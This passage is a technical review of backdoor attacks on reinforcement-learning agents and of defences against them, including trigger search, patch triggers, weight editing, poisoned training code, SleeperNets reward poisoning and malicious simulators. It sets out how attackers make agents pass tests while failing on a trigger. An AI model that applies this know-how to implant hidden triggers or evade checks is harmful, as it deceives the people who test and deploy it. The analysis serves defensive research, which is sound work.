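A sequence that makes an agent fail may exploit a natural weakness instead of a backdoor. In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker that lay on the ground and often made a runner with no backdoor fall without touching it. Chen and colleagues accept a humanoid trigger if the agent falls, so a sequence that exploits a natural weakness could pass their test. Their humanoids play Run to Goal, which Gleave and colleagues left out because it has the same setup as You Shall Not Pass with a different winning condition. Humanoids in Run to Goal therefore probably have similar weaknesses.

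Even very strong agents can have weaknesses of this kind. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Although the adversaries did not play Go well, they won more than 97 percent of their games by tricking KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and beat KataGo without computer help, and the weakness remained after KataGo had trained against the attack. To a defender, this would look very much like a backdoor, since an opponent who knows the right moves can make an otherwise excellent player lose.

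The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, which suggests a way to distinguish a natural weakness from a backdoor. If a sequence also defeats independently trained agents, it probably exploits a shared natural weakness, because a backdoor should affect only the Trojan agent. A sequence that defeats only one agent could exploit either, since a natural weakness may also be unique to that agent.

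Neither team's search found any triggers in benign agents, which is the best evidence that the searches find backdoors. The benign agents that Guo and colleagues tested included 50 in You Shall Not Pass, where the blocker had exposed a severe natural weakness. They conclude that their triggers are not "natural Trojans".

The searches may have been too short to find weaknesses like the one the blocker exploited. Gleave and colleagues trained the blocker for 20 million steps, while 1,000 episodes of a ten-step search amount to about 10,000 steps. The blocker could also act throughout the game, whereas the probing policy in PolicyCleanse stops after ten steps and waits. An agent that fails only while its opponent keeps exploiting a weakness would often recover during the wait, but a Trojan agent that remembers its trigger goes on failing.

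The clean results therefore suggest only that weaknesses a short search can find are rare in benign agents and common in Trojans, so finding one is strong evidence of a backdoor. A longer search for rarer triggers is also more likely to find natural weaknesses, so the defender would have to repeat it on benign agents with the same larger budget.

Random movements often trigger the Trojan ants, and Gleave and colleagues' results suggest that a natural weakness is unlikely to be the reason. In Sumo and You Shall Not Pass, opponents that moved at random won less than 1 percent of their games against normally trained agents. Their trained adversaries also did poorly against ants, perhaps because an ant observes fewer numbers that its opponent can control. But in Kick and Defend, a penalty shoot-out between humanoids, random and motionless opponents won 30 to 50 percent of games, so losing to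 a strange opponent is weaker evidence of a backdoor in that game.

If random movements can set off the Trojan ant, however, the sequences found by a search need not closely resemble the attacker's trigger. Chen and colleagues measured the distance between the two. They took one true trigger per environment and compared it with 100 sequences found by Plan2Cleanse and 100 sequences of ordinary play by a benign agent:

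| Trojan agent | True trigger to found sequences | True trigger to ordinary play |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 2.512 | 3.703 |
| Ant | 1.884 | 2.384 |
| Radio network, least responsive | 0.775 | 1.114 |

The found sequences were closer to the true trigger than ordinary play was in every environment, by 21 percent for the ant and about 30 percent for the others. Chen and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the search recovers the implanted pattern. But ordinary play is a weak comparison. A sequence could be closer than running to a bent-arm trigger simply because it does not involve running. It would be more informative to measure how close the sequences that the search rejected were to the true trigger. If they were just as close, the distances would not be evidence that the search had found the attacker's trigger.

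Guo and colleagues reached a similar result by plotting the sequences on two-dimensional maps. For the humanoids, the found triggers were close to the true one and far from normal play. For the ants, the true trigger was on the boundary between the found triggers and normal play. In both papers, the match was weakest on the ant, where random search also did best.

The Trojan humanoids in Sumo fit neither explanation. According to the appendix of PolicyCleanse, they often failed when the opponent did almost anything unusual, and even an untrained probing policy could make them fail. Guo and colleagues suspect that these agents had learned the behaviour of normal opponents too narrowly. The weakness was a side effect of implanting the backdoor, so finding it correctly identifies the agent as a Trojan. But it reveals little about which movement the attacker chose as the trigger, and a defender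 who retrained the agent only on the movements found by the search might leave the real trigger working.

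## Image patches and other perturbations as moves of the adversary

Unlike the robot games and the radio network, Breakout and other single-player Atari games have no real second player, so Chen and colleagues treat image patches in their two-agent game as triggers of length one, with an adversary that chooses whether and where to show them. But the two-agent game needs some changes before a patch can have any effect, and their Atari method does not search through patch placements.

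### The standard patch trigger

The usual example is the grey square from *TrojDRL*. Kiourti and colleagues describe it with a mask $\lambda$ and a pattern $\Delta$. If $s_{ij}$ is a pixel of the agent's input, the patched pixel is

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = (1 - \lambda_{ij})\, s_{ij} + \lambda_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}.$$

The pattern replaces the pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The agent's input is several recent frames, and only the latest one contained the square. Chen and colleagues in effect let the adversary choose $\lambda$ at each step.

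Kiourti and colleagues also state what a successful backdoor has to achieve. Let $R(\pi, \mathcal{E})$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the clean environment and $R(\pi, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})$ its reward when the patch is present. For a normal policy $\pi^*$ and a backdoored policy $\tilde{\pi}$, the attacker wants to make $R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde{\pi}, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})$ as large as possible, subject to

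$$|R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\tilde{\pi}, \mathcal{E})| < \epsilon_1, \qquad |R(\pi^*, \mathcal{E}) - R(\pi^*, \tilde{\mathcal{E}})| < \epsilon_2.$$

The $\epsilon_1$ condition requires the backdoored agent to play normally without the patch, and the $\epsilon_2$ condition requires the patch not to harm a normal agent. In Breakout, a normal agent survived for an average of 723 states with the patch in view and 613 without it, so the patch did not harm it. The backdoored agents survived for 621 to 741 states without the patch, but only 20 to 26 with it.

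### Why the patch has no effect in the original game

Because the players of the two-agent game move simultaneously, the adversary's action $b$ at step $t$ cannot influence the agent's action $a$ at that step, only the reward and the next state. A patch does the opposite. It influences the agent's action at step $t$, but once that action is given, the patch makes no difference to the reward or the next state:

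$$\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a, b) = \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \mathcal{R}(s, a, b) = \mathcal{R}(s, a).$$

If $s$ is the true state of the game and the Trojan agent's policy $\pi$ is frozen, the averaged rules that the adversary faces become

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \mathcal{R}_\pi(s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \mathcal{R}(s, a).$$

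The adversary's action does not appear on the right-hand sides, so every patch leads to the same future as no patch. A search of this game therefore cannot find the trigger.

Research on agents without backdoors had already drawn this distinction. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) contrasts its problem with Littman's Markov game, in which both players see the true state and the opponent can change it. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of Atari, where changing the pixels does not move the object in the simulator.

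*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for radio-network controllers, contains a compact formula for the backdoor case:

$$s_t^\dagger = s_t + f(s_{0:t}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi^\dagger(s_t^\dagger), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The agent acts on the altered state $s_t^\dagger$, while the environment continues from the true state $s_t$. The trigger function $f$ can depend on everything the agent has observed so far, so a perturbation trigger need not be a one-step trigger.

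### Three ways to repair the model

One can keep the simultaneous moves by making the patch part of the state. Let $x$ be the true state of the game and $p$ the patch now on the screen, with "no patch" as one of its values. The adversary's action then determines the next patch:

$$\mathcal{T}^{+}(x', p' \mid x, p, a, b) = \mathcal{T}(x' \mid x, a)\, \mathbf{1}[p' = b].$$

The set $\mathcal{S}^{\text{triggered}}$ consists of the states in which $p$ is the trigger. This version fits Chen and colleagues' definition exactly. The Trojan policy is Markovian as long as the agent reacts only to the patch it currently sees.

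The drawback is that the adversary has to choose a patch one step early, before seeing the frame on which it will appear. This hardly matters in a predictable game. But suppose a car approaches a junction from the left or the right at random, and a Trojan driver turns left when it sees one patch and right when it sees another. An adversary that sees the car before choosing a patch can cause a crash every time, but one that has to choose a step earlier succeeds only half the time. A defender using this model would therefore underestimate the danger.

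The delay also affects how deep the search must be. Chen and colleagues set the search depth to one step in Atari, matching the trigger length of one. At that depth, the detection objective for a delayed patch would be a single reward, which the agent earns before the patch appears. All patches would get the same score, so the search would need a depth of at least two steps to distinguish them.

Letting the adversary move first avoids the delay. The adversary sees the state and chooses a patch, and the agent then responds to both:

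$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, b)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \mathcal{R}_\pi(s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, b)\, \mathcal{R}(s, a).$$

The patch now matters because it changes the agent's action. The order of moves matches that of a real patch attack, and an adversary facing a frozen agent still has an ordinary MDP to solve. The moves are no longer simultaneous, but splitting each time step in two and letting only one player act in each half makes this a standard Markov game again. A discount factor of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ per half-step keeps the ranking of policies the same.

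However, this version can give the agent too much information, because $\pi(a \mid s, b)$ takes the true state and the patch as separate inputs. This is harmless if the patch sits in an empty corner. But if the patch covers the ball in Breakout, a real agent cannot see the ball, while the agent in the model still receives the ball's position through $s$.

The third option is to add an observation function $O(s, b)$, which returns the picture that the agent actually receives, with the patch pasted over whatever was there:

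$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi\bigl(a \mid O(s, b)\bigr)\, \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, a).$$

This preserves the timing and the possibility that a patch hides something. It is close to the state-adversarial MDP that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. Their model adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of states that the adversary can display when the true state is $s$. The agent acts on the displayed state, and the environment continues from the true one.

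Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the worst adversary for a frozen agent is again an ordinary MDP. The adversary's action is the state $\hat{s}$ to display, its reward is the negated reward of the agent, and the transition rule is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

A large penalty stops the adversary from displaying anything outside $B(s)$. The same argument works for patches if the adversary chooses $b$ and the agent sees $O(s, b)$. Chen and colleagues' detection objective therefore also applies to patches, although their five-item definition of the game does not include an observation function.

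Mitigation is harder to carry over to altered observations. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that an agent facing a fixed adversary of this kind has to solve a partially observable MDP instead of an ordinary one, so its best policy may need memory. Their example is a small grid world where the adversary can report a neighbouring cell as the agent's position. An agent that normally reached its goal easily kept walking into a trap under this attack, but a policy with eight memory states almost completely cancelled the adversary's effect.

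If the adversary can adapt to the agent, there may be no best policy among those that react only to the current observation. The 2020 paper gives an example with three states and two actions, where one action in each state earns +1 and the other earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, always choosing correctly earns a return of 100 without an adversary. An adversary that can display any state makes this policy choose wrongly every time, reducing its return to 0. Choosing by coin toss earns an expected 50 from every state, whatever the adversary displays. Always taking the first action earns 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third, so the agent has to trade one starting state off against another.

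A defender avoids this difficulty if they can read the true state from a simulator and plan from there, as Chen and colleagues assume. A defender who wants to retrain the agent to cope with patches on its own still faces it.

### A signal with no physical effect

An opponent who bends an arm also shifts its weight, and may block the other robot or bump into it. The grey square affects the game only through the agent's response, so the defender does not have to subtract a physical effect from the drop in return. The defender can also show the agent the same frame with and without the square and compare its actions, without simulating what happens next.

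Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, base a defence on this property. They train a network on clean runs to predict the next state from the previous state and the agent's action. If the observed state is too far from the prediction, the agent acts on the prediction instead. The defence raised the agent's performance from 57.57 to 101.7 percent of normal under a one-step attack, and from 4.74 to 95.49 percent under a two-step attack. A longer attack would be harder to handle because the network would have to use its own predictions as input, and the errors would accumulate.

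The same defence would be poorly suited to a behavioural trigger. A bent arm is part of the actual next state, so replacing the observation with a prediction would hide the opponent's true position from the agent.

However, even a pure signal can badly harm an agent without a backdoor. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary, without access to the agent's weights, to alter the 111 numbers that a simulated ant observes, each by at most 0.15. The ant's average reward fell from 5,687 to −872, while random noise within the same limit reduced it only to 5,261. If a defender allows every small change to the observation as a move, a good search will therefore find very harmful moves against clean agents too. Restricting the adversary to small patches should reduce this problem, but the defender must then guess what form the trigger takes.

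### How many patches there are

If the defender knows the pattern, the adversary has only 50 moves on Chen and colleagues' seven-by-seven grid. The defender could keep the patch in one cell until the agent loses a life, then try the next cell. In Breakout, the backdoored agents lasted about 24 states with the patch and normal agents several hundred, so 49 such runs might well be enough.

But the defender normally does not know the pattern. A three-by-three patch with 256 grey levels per pixel has $256^9$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$, possible patterns in each position. Describing the adversary's move as "whether and where" to place the patch leaves out its pattern, which accounts for nearly all of the search space.

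The numbers are similar for agents that do not use images. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TooBadRL*, define a trigger that overwrites some entries of the agent's input with fixed values:

$$s'_j = \begin{cases} v_j, & j \in \mathcal{I}_{\text{trig}}, \\ s_j, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, observes 11 numbers. If the adversary can set one of them to any of 100 values, it has 1,100 moves besides doing nothing. If it can change any combination of them, it has $101^{11}$ moves, or about $10^{22}$, including doing nothing. Li and colleagues found that an attack's success varies greatly with which number is changed and what value it is set to, so testing a single value for each number could miss the trigger.

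A defender does not need to find the exact trigger pattern if the network also reacts to similar ones. With access to the weights, the defender can also use gradients to improve a candidate pattern. Kiourti and colleagues tried this with Neural Cleanse, a defence from image classification that reconstructs triggers. It found a pattern close to the grey square when the backdoor made the agent take a specific action, but failed when the backdoor made the agent act at random, because there was no single target action to optimize for. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) also reconstructs the trigger by optimization. Both methods need access to the weights, which a black-box defender lacks.

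### What Plan2Cleanse does in Atari

Plan2Cleanse avoids having to search the huge number of patterns by painting over cells instead of placing patches. If only one cell in a frame changes the agent's action when painted over, that frame counts as a vote for that cell. Chen and colleagues describe this as a tree search of depth one, with 49 "screening actions".

This works only if some of the frames already contain the trigger. In the main test, the researchers collected 1,000 frames with a four-by-four patch in about 10 percent of them. On the robots, the defender can produce the trigger by trying out movements before anyone uses the agent. In Atari, painting over cells reveals nothing until the attacker has shown the patch.

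The procedure uses neither the return nor the transition rule, so the Atari results are evidence that one can locate a patch by covering it up, but they provide little evidence about whether searching the two-agent game would find one.

The table shows the votes for four patch patterns. The last row shows the votes for the most popular cell of a benign agent that saw frames with the patch.

| Patch | Frames with exactly one change | Votes for the cell | Share |
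|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |
| Checkerboard | 64 | 60 | 93.8% |
| Equals sign | 62 | 44 | 71.0% |
| Cross | 50 | 35 | 70.0% |
| None (benign agent) | 18 | 9 | 50.0% |

A random guess would pick the right cell about 2 percent of the time, so the method locates these patches well. It is less clear that it can tell a Trojan agent from a benign one. If the cell with the most votes counts as a trigger, the benign agent would be flagged as a Trojan unless two cells tied at nine votes. Chen and colleagues clear it because its top cell does not have more than half of the votes, and because nine votes are less than 1 percent of the 1,000 frames. But the square patch got only 14 votes, or 1.4 percent. The five-vote difference is small and comes from one set of frames for each agent.

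The vote count also depends on the patch staying in the same place. In normal play, painting over the ball may change the agent's action, but the ball moves, so its votes should be spread over many cells. A patch that always appears in the same place gets its votes in one cell. If the attacker moved the patch from frame to frame, as the formal model allows, its votes would also be spread out.

A patch can also lie across two cells. The cells are 12 pixels wide, so this would happen to about 40 percent of four-by-four patches placed at random on an 84-by-84 screen. If painting over either cell alone disabled the patch, the action would change in both cases and the method would discard the frame.

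### Projecting the patch away

Chen and colleagues compare their scores with those of BIRD and of Provable Defense, which Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. Provable Defense does not look for the trigger. It uses clean observations to estimate a "safe subspace", which contains the directions in which normal observations vary, and projects every new observation onto it before the agent acts. If $P$ is the projection, $s$ lies in the safe subspace and the trigger adds a change $\delta$ at right angles to it, then

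$$P(s + \delta) = Ps + P\delta = s + 0 = s.$$

The agent sees the clean state, whatever the trigger was. If the pixels in the corner of the screen hardly vary during normal play, the grey square lies almost entirely outside the safe subspace, so the defence removes it. In the game, the defence makes a class of adversary moves harmless without identifying any of them.

Bharti and colleagues guarantee a return within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, even when triggers are present, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

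$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \epsilon^2},$$

where $D$ is the dimension of the state. Four frames of 84 by 84 pixels have 28,224 dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the expression comes to about 280 million, before an unspecified constant factor. Chen and colleagues gave the method 12,000 clean steps, so its good results in practice go well beyond what the guarantee covers.

The guarantee also depends on the trigger being outside the safe subspace. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) built a Breakout agent whose trigger looks like a missing tile in the wall. Tiles often disappear in Breakout, so this change lies within the safe subspace, although the rules of the game never produce this gap. The projection left the trigger in place and the agent's performance did not recover. The defence also took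 several days to run, longer than training the agent. *ORAN-DEFEND* reports full recovery with as few as eight clean states, but it relies on the same assumption about the trigger, so it would probably also fail to remove triggers inside the safe subspace.

### Scores in Pong and Breakout

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the patch appeared in 25 percent of frames in Pong and 20 percent in Breakout. Each Pong game ended after one point, so a score of 1 means the agent won every game and a score of 0 means it won half of them. Breakout games lasted at most 550 steps.

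| Defence | Pong with patch | Pong without | Breakout with patch | Breakout without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.037 | 0.867 | 6.45 | 8.22 |
| BIRD | 0.960 | 0.960 | 19.90 | 19.90 |
| Provable Defense | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

The three newer defences are practically tied in Pong. In Breakout, Provable Defense restores 78 percent of the points lost to the patch, Plan2Cleanse 64 percent and BIRD 55 percent. Without the patch, Plan2Cleanse does not interfere with the agent, so the score does not change. Neural Cleanse lowers the score a lot, and the other defences lower it a little.

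The scores for BIRD and Provable Defense are identical to the last digit with and without the patch. This could happen if the researchers used the same random seeds and the defences removed every trace of the patch. The size of the patch is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues give it as three by three, but the Pong scores with the patch match those they report elsewhere for a four-by-four patch.

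Plan2Cleanse presents needing no clean data as an advantage. But it needs frames that contain the trigger, whereas Provable Defense and BIRD can be set up without them. Someone checking an agent before using it can usually produce clean frames but not triggered ones, while someone whose agent is already under attack may have plenty of triggered frames but no way to tell which frames are clean.

After locating the patch, Plan2Cleanse overrides the agent by simulating 20 steps ahead, which takes 600 to 1,000 simulated steps per action. In Breakout, 20 steps is about the time between two hits of the ball on the paddle, so the simulation often shows whether the agent is about to miss. Unlike the screening, this part uses the transition rule and the return. Painting over the suspicious cell in every frame before the agent receives it would take less computation. The comparison does not include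 this option, so it is hard to know whether the planning is necessary.

Plan2Cleanse became less effective as the patch got larger. In Pong, it scored 0.993 against a three-by-three patch, 0.950 against a four-by-four and 0.753 against a five-by-five, which means it lost about one game in 290, one in 40 and one in eight. The undefended agent lost about half its games at every size, so the larger patches were not simply more harmful. The score also depended on the pattern, since with four-by-four patches it was 0.973 for the equals sign but only 0.787 for the cross. Chen and colleagues regard all these results as robust and do not explain the decline. Poor detection does not seem to be the whole reason, because the voting located the cross and the equals sign about equally well.

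### Sensors that the attacker cannot alter

In Atari, the image is all that the agent receives, so an attacker who controls the image controls the whole observation. Robots often have several sensors. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested patches on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot with a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor but could not change the LiDAR readings. If $x$ is the camera image and $\ell$ the LiDAR reading, the observation function becomes

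$$O\bigl((x, \ell), b\bigr) = \bigl(\tau_b(x),\, \ell\bigr),$$

where $\tau_b$ adds patch $b$ to the image.

Fixed triggers were much less reliable under these conditions. The *TrojDRL* attack, which had controlled Atari agents 99 to 100 percent of the time, succeeded in 34.5 percent of trials on a robot trained with PPO and 43.9 percent on one trained with a related algorithm. Huang and colleagues designed an attack for this setting that uses a varied family of patches, and it succeeded in 83.5 and 76.3 percent of trials, respectively.

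They attribute the difference mainly to the LiDAR. The robot may see the same patch with a clear path ahead or with a wall beside it, so the combined observation differs each time. But they also mention that a real camera does not always capture a patch the same way, and it is unclear from these results how much each cause contributes.

The extra sensor reduces the set of adversary actions that the defender has to consider. A search that could alter every input might find a combination of image and LiDAR readings that makes the robot crash but that no printed patch could produce. Leaving out such combinations saves the defender time and avoids some false alarms.

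The attacker also has less control over timing. In Atari, the adversary can add or remove the patch at every step. A printed patch stays on the floor, so the attacker makes one choice before the robot sets off, and the robot's movements determine when the patch comes into view and where it appears in the image. The patch is best modelled as part of the true state, with the camera image computed from the robot's position. It falls between the grey square and the bent arm because it is a real object in the environment but has practically no physical effect.

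On the other hand, the defender has to test each candidate patch more thoroughly. If the right patch works only 34.5 percent of the time, a single test will usually miss it. The defender would need 11 independent tests, with the robot in different surroundings, for a 99 percent chance of seeing it work at least once.

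## Implanting the backdoor: training, stealth and the attacker's own goal

The two-agent game starts with a finished Trojan agent. The game's definition does not depend on how the agent got its policy, so it applies to any backdoor. Chen and colleagues therefore allow for attackers who implant one during or after training.

The two-agent game leaves out everything the attacker does before handing over the agent. It doesn't model the poisoning rate (the share of training observations that contain the trigger) or stealth (the requirement that the agent play well enough to pass its tests). It also takes the Trojan policy as given and solves only for the trigger, although one attacker designs both.

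### Backdoors added after training

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) lists five earlier attacks, all of which tamper with training, and adds two that enter elsewhere. In one, the attacker edits the weights of a finished agent, without needing any training data, and passes it off as the original. In six Atari games, the edited agents took the attacker's chosen action in more than 99 percent of triggered states. Without the trigger, they kept between 85 and 100 percent of a benign agent's performance. SHINE and BIRD, two defences that retrain the agent, hardly helped. In Breakout, SHINE brought a conventionally backdoored agent's average score to 330, but an edited agent's only to 5.

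The two-agent game already covers the edited agent, because the new weights define another Trojan policy. The trigger may be harder to find, though, since an edit can make the network respond only to patterns very close to it, which leaves few near-misses to guide a search. Painting over parts of triggered frames, as Plan2Cleanse does in Atari, should still work, because covering any part of the trigger would disable it.

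Vyas and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return an edited agent can lose without the trigger. The limit is tighter when the replaced weights are smaller. However, the proof covers networks with one hidden layer and continuous actions, while Atari agents choose among discrete moves, so the measured scores are better evidence that the edited agents would pass a test.

Their other attack corrupts shared training code, so that every agent trained with it acquires a backdoor. If a user discovers the backdoor and retrains the agent with the same code, the new agent will have a backdoor too. Vyas and colleagues conclude that no defence based on retraining can work here, although they tested SHINE and BIRD only on the edited agents. Overriding the agent's actions during play does not depend on the training code. But a user who retrains also has to search the new agent for triggers, and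 the game does not represent this need because it contains only one fixed policy.

### Designing the policy and the trigger together

An attacker who controls both the policy and the trigger can choose a policy that is easy to disrupt. Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 18 or a short one past a trap. On the short route, it slips into the trap with probability 0.1 and receives a reward of −10. Otherwise it receives 20. The short route is worth $0.9 \times 20 - 0.1 \times 10 = 17$. If the attacker can raise the probability of slipping to 0.3 by making the floor more slippery, the short route's value drops to 11.

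An honest robot takes the safe route, where the slippery floor makes no difference. The attacker supplies a robot that takes the short route. In a test, this robot scores only 6 percent below the best possible result, but it loses a third of its value when the attacker interferes.

Wei and colleagues formalise this kind of attack as a constrained Markov game. The first player chooses the robot's action $a$. The second chooses $k$, which selects either the normal dynamics $P_0$ or one of several slightly altered versions. The second player sees the robot's state only some of the time, so it keeps a finite memory $q$ of what it has observed. The state of the game is the pair $(s, q)$, and the transition rule is

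$$T(s', q' \mid s, q, a, k) = \sum_{o} E(o \mid s')\, P_k(s' \mid s, a)\, \mathbf{1}[q' = u(q, o)],$$

where $E(o \mid s')$ is the probability that the attacker observes $o$ when the robot is in $s'$, and $u$ updates the memory. The first player's policy $\pi_0$ depends only on $s$, and the second player's policy $\pi_1$ only on $q$. Together they solve

$$\max_{\pi_0, \pi_1} V^{\text{att}}(\pi_0, \pi_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\text{vic}}(\pi_0) \ge (1 - \varepsilon)\, V^*.$$

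$V^{\text{att}}$ is the attacker's return with the trigger active, $V^{\text{vic}}$ is the robot's return without it, and $V^*$ is the best return any policy could achieve without it. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ sets how far the robot's return may fall below $V^*$.

The two players cooperate to maximise the attacker's return. The victim is not a player, and its interests appear only in the constraint that the robot must pass its tests. In Chen and colleagues' game, by contrast, the second player works against the Trojan agent.

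The Trojan policy is also different. The robot follows the same policy throughout, and this policy does badly when the dynamics change. It has no failing mode and does not detect a signal.

### A robot on a six-by-six grid

Wei and colleagues tested their method on a six-by-six grid containing a target worth 20, another worth 2, and traps with a penalty of 10. The robot normally moves in its intended direction with probability 0.8 and drifts to each side with probability 0.1. The attacker can remove the drift or raise its probability to 0.3 on each side, and sees the robot's position 80 percent of the time.

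When the attacker wanted to minimise the robot's return and the tolerance was 0.2, the robot's policy had a value of 13.49 without the trigger and 1.27 with it. A tolerance of 0 required the policy to be optimal without the trigger, and its value with the trigger was then 7.67.

The second result shows that altered dynamics would also hurt an honest robot. The constraint limits the best possible value to about 16.9, so the optimal robot lost no more than about 9.2 points because of the trigger, while the other robot lost 12.2. At least 3 of those 12.2 points therefore seem to come from how the attacker designed the policy, and the rest could be the physical effect of worse dynamics.

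The interference is also less subtle than Wei and colleagues suggest. They require every transition probability to stay close to its normal value, and give the maximum change as 0.2. This is correct for the drift to each side, but the probability of moving in the intended direction falls by 0.4, from 0.8 to 0.4. In 20 moves at the higher drift, about 8 would go as intended instead of 16, which is not hard to notice.

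In another experiment, the attacker had a separate reward of 20 when the robot reached the low-value target, 10 when it fell into a trap, and −2 when it reached the high-value target. With the trigger active, the victim's value was −1.40 and the attacker's was 4.73. Reaching the low-value target, which earns the attacker the most, is mildly good for the victim, but Wei and colleagues explain that traps lie near that target, so steering the robot there also makes it more likely to fall into one.

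This attacker did more harm than the one trying to do as much harm as possible (−1.40 compared with 1.27). Wei and colleagues take this to mean that directly opposed goals are not always the worst case for the victim. But if the settings were otherwise the same, the harm-maximizing attacker could have used this attacker's policy and trigger, and would have preferred them. Its search must therefore have stopped at a local optimum, which is all their algorithm is guaranteed to find. A defender who searches with the negated reward may miss the worst trigger for the same reason, so trying other scores could help even if the defender cares only about the return.

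### A training task with the trigger built in

In Wei and colleagues' model, the attacker supplies a finished policy. If the victim trains the agent instead, the attacker has to get the victim's learning algorithm to produce the backdoor. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) models this with a malicious MDP. The victim wants to train an agent on an ordinary MDP, $M$, but the attacker tampers with the data so that the agent learns to solve a different one, $M'$.

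$M'$ contains every ordinary state $s$ and a triggered copy $\tilde{s}$ of it. The game moves between situations as before, but at each step the agent sees the triggered copy with probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate:

$$T'(s' \mid s, a) = (1 - \beta)\, T(s' \mid s, a), \qquad T'(\tilde{s}' \mid s, a) = \beta\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

The same rule applies if the current state is a triggered copy. The attacker has two separate objectives for the trained policy $\pi^+$. The first is attack success, the average probability of taking the target action $a^+$ in triggered states. The second is stealth, which requires $\pi^+$ to perform about as well in the ordinary task as a cleanly trained policy $\pi$:

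$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\pi^+(a^+ \mid \tilde{s})\bigr], \qquad \min\; \mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\,|V^M_{\pi^+}(s) - V^M_{\pi}(s)|\,\bigr].$$

$M'$ has only one decision-maker and its trigger appears at random, so it cannot represent an attacker who waits for the most damaging moment. A defender who wants to know what such an attacker could do to the trained agent still needs the two-agent game.

Earlier attacks, including *TrojDRL*, rewarded the target action in a triggered state with a fixed $+c$ and punished every other action with $-c$. Suppose $c = 1$ and the target action crashes a car that would otherwise go on to earn 10. The reward and penalty together give crashing an advantage of only 2, which is less than the 10 lost, so the agent drives on. A larger $c$ can lead the agent to take a longer route to collect more bonuses, which harms its normal performance. Rathbun and colleagues prove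 that in some tasks no fixed $c$ achieves both success and stealth.

Their alternative lets the altered rewards depend on how much the agent's current policy expects to earn later, so that future consequences cancel out. For every policy $\pi$, the values in $M'$ are then

$$V^{M'}_\pi(\tilde{s}) = \pi(a^+ \mid \tilde{s}), \qquad V^{M'}_\pi(s) = V^M_\pi(s).$$

The value of a triggered state is just the probability of taking the target action, and ordinary states keep their original values. An optimal policy for $M'$ therefore always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal for $M$. (Strictly speaking, $M'$ is not an ordinary MDP, because its rewards depend on the policy.)

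The proof assumes that triggered copies never occur in the ordinary task and that each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary state. A patch that hides the ball in Breakout would break the second condition, because frames that differ only in the ball's position could become identical. Rathbun and colleagues report that in practice the attack works even when these conditions do not hold exactly.

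Across six tasks, the attack had a 100 percent success rate, and the backdoored agents earned at least 96.5 percent of a clean agent's return. In Breakout, poisoning one training observation in 100,000 was enough. However, the altered rewards can become arbitrarily large, which makes them easier to spot.

### When the attacker supplies the simulator

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who cannot see or change the rewards. The victim trains an agent in a simulator that the attacker wrote, but calculates the rewards separately. The attacker can alter only what the agent observes and how the simulator responds to its actions.

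The malicious MDP again has triggered copies of states, a poisoning rate, and separate objectives for success and stealth, but this time the attacker alters the transitions. If the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, training continues as if it had acted normally. If it takes any other action, the simulator temporarily carries out random actions instead of the agent's.

In a task where normal play earns 1 per step, random play earns 0 on average and $\gamma = 0.9$, taking the target action is worth 10. Losing control for five steps instead is worth $0.9^5 \times 10 \approx 5.9$, so the agent learns to take the target action.

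Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in $M'$ takes the target action in every triggered state, and is also optimal in $M$ on ordinary states. The main assumption is that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. For a finite set of actions $A$, they call a policy reasonable if it beats a random action in every state,

$$V_\pi(s) > \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a} Q_\pi(s, a),$$

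and assume that for every unreasonable policy there is a reasonable one that does better. As in *SleeperNets*, the triggered copies must also lie outside the ordinary states.

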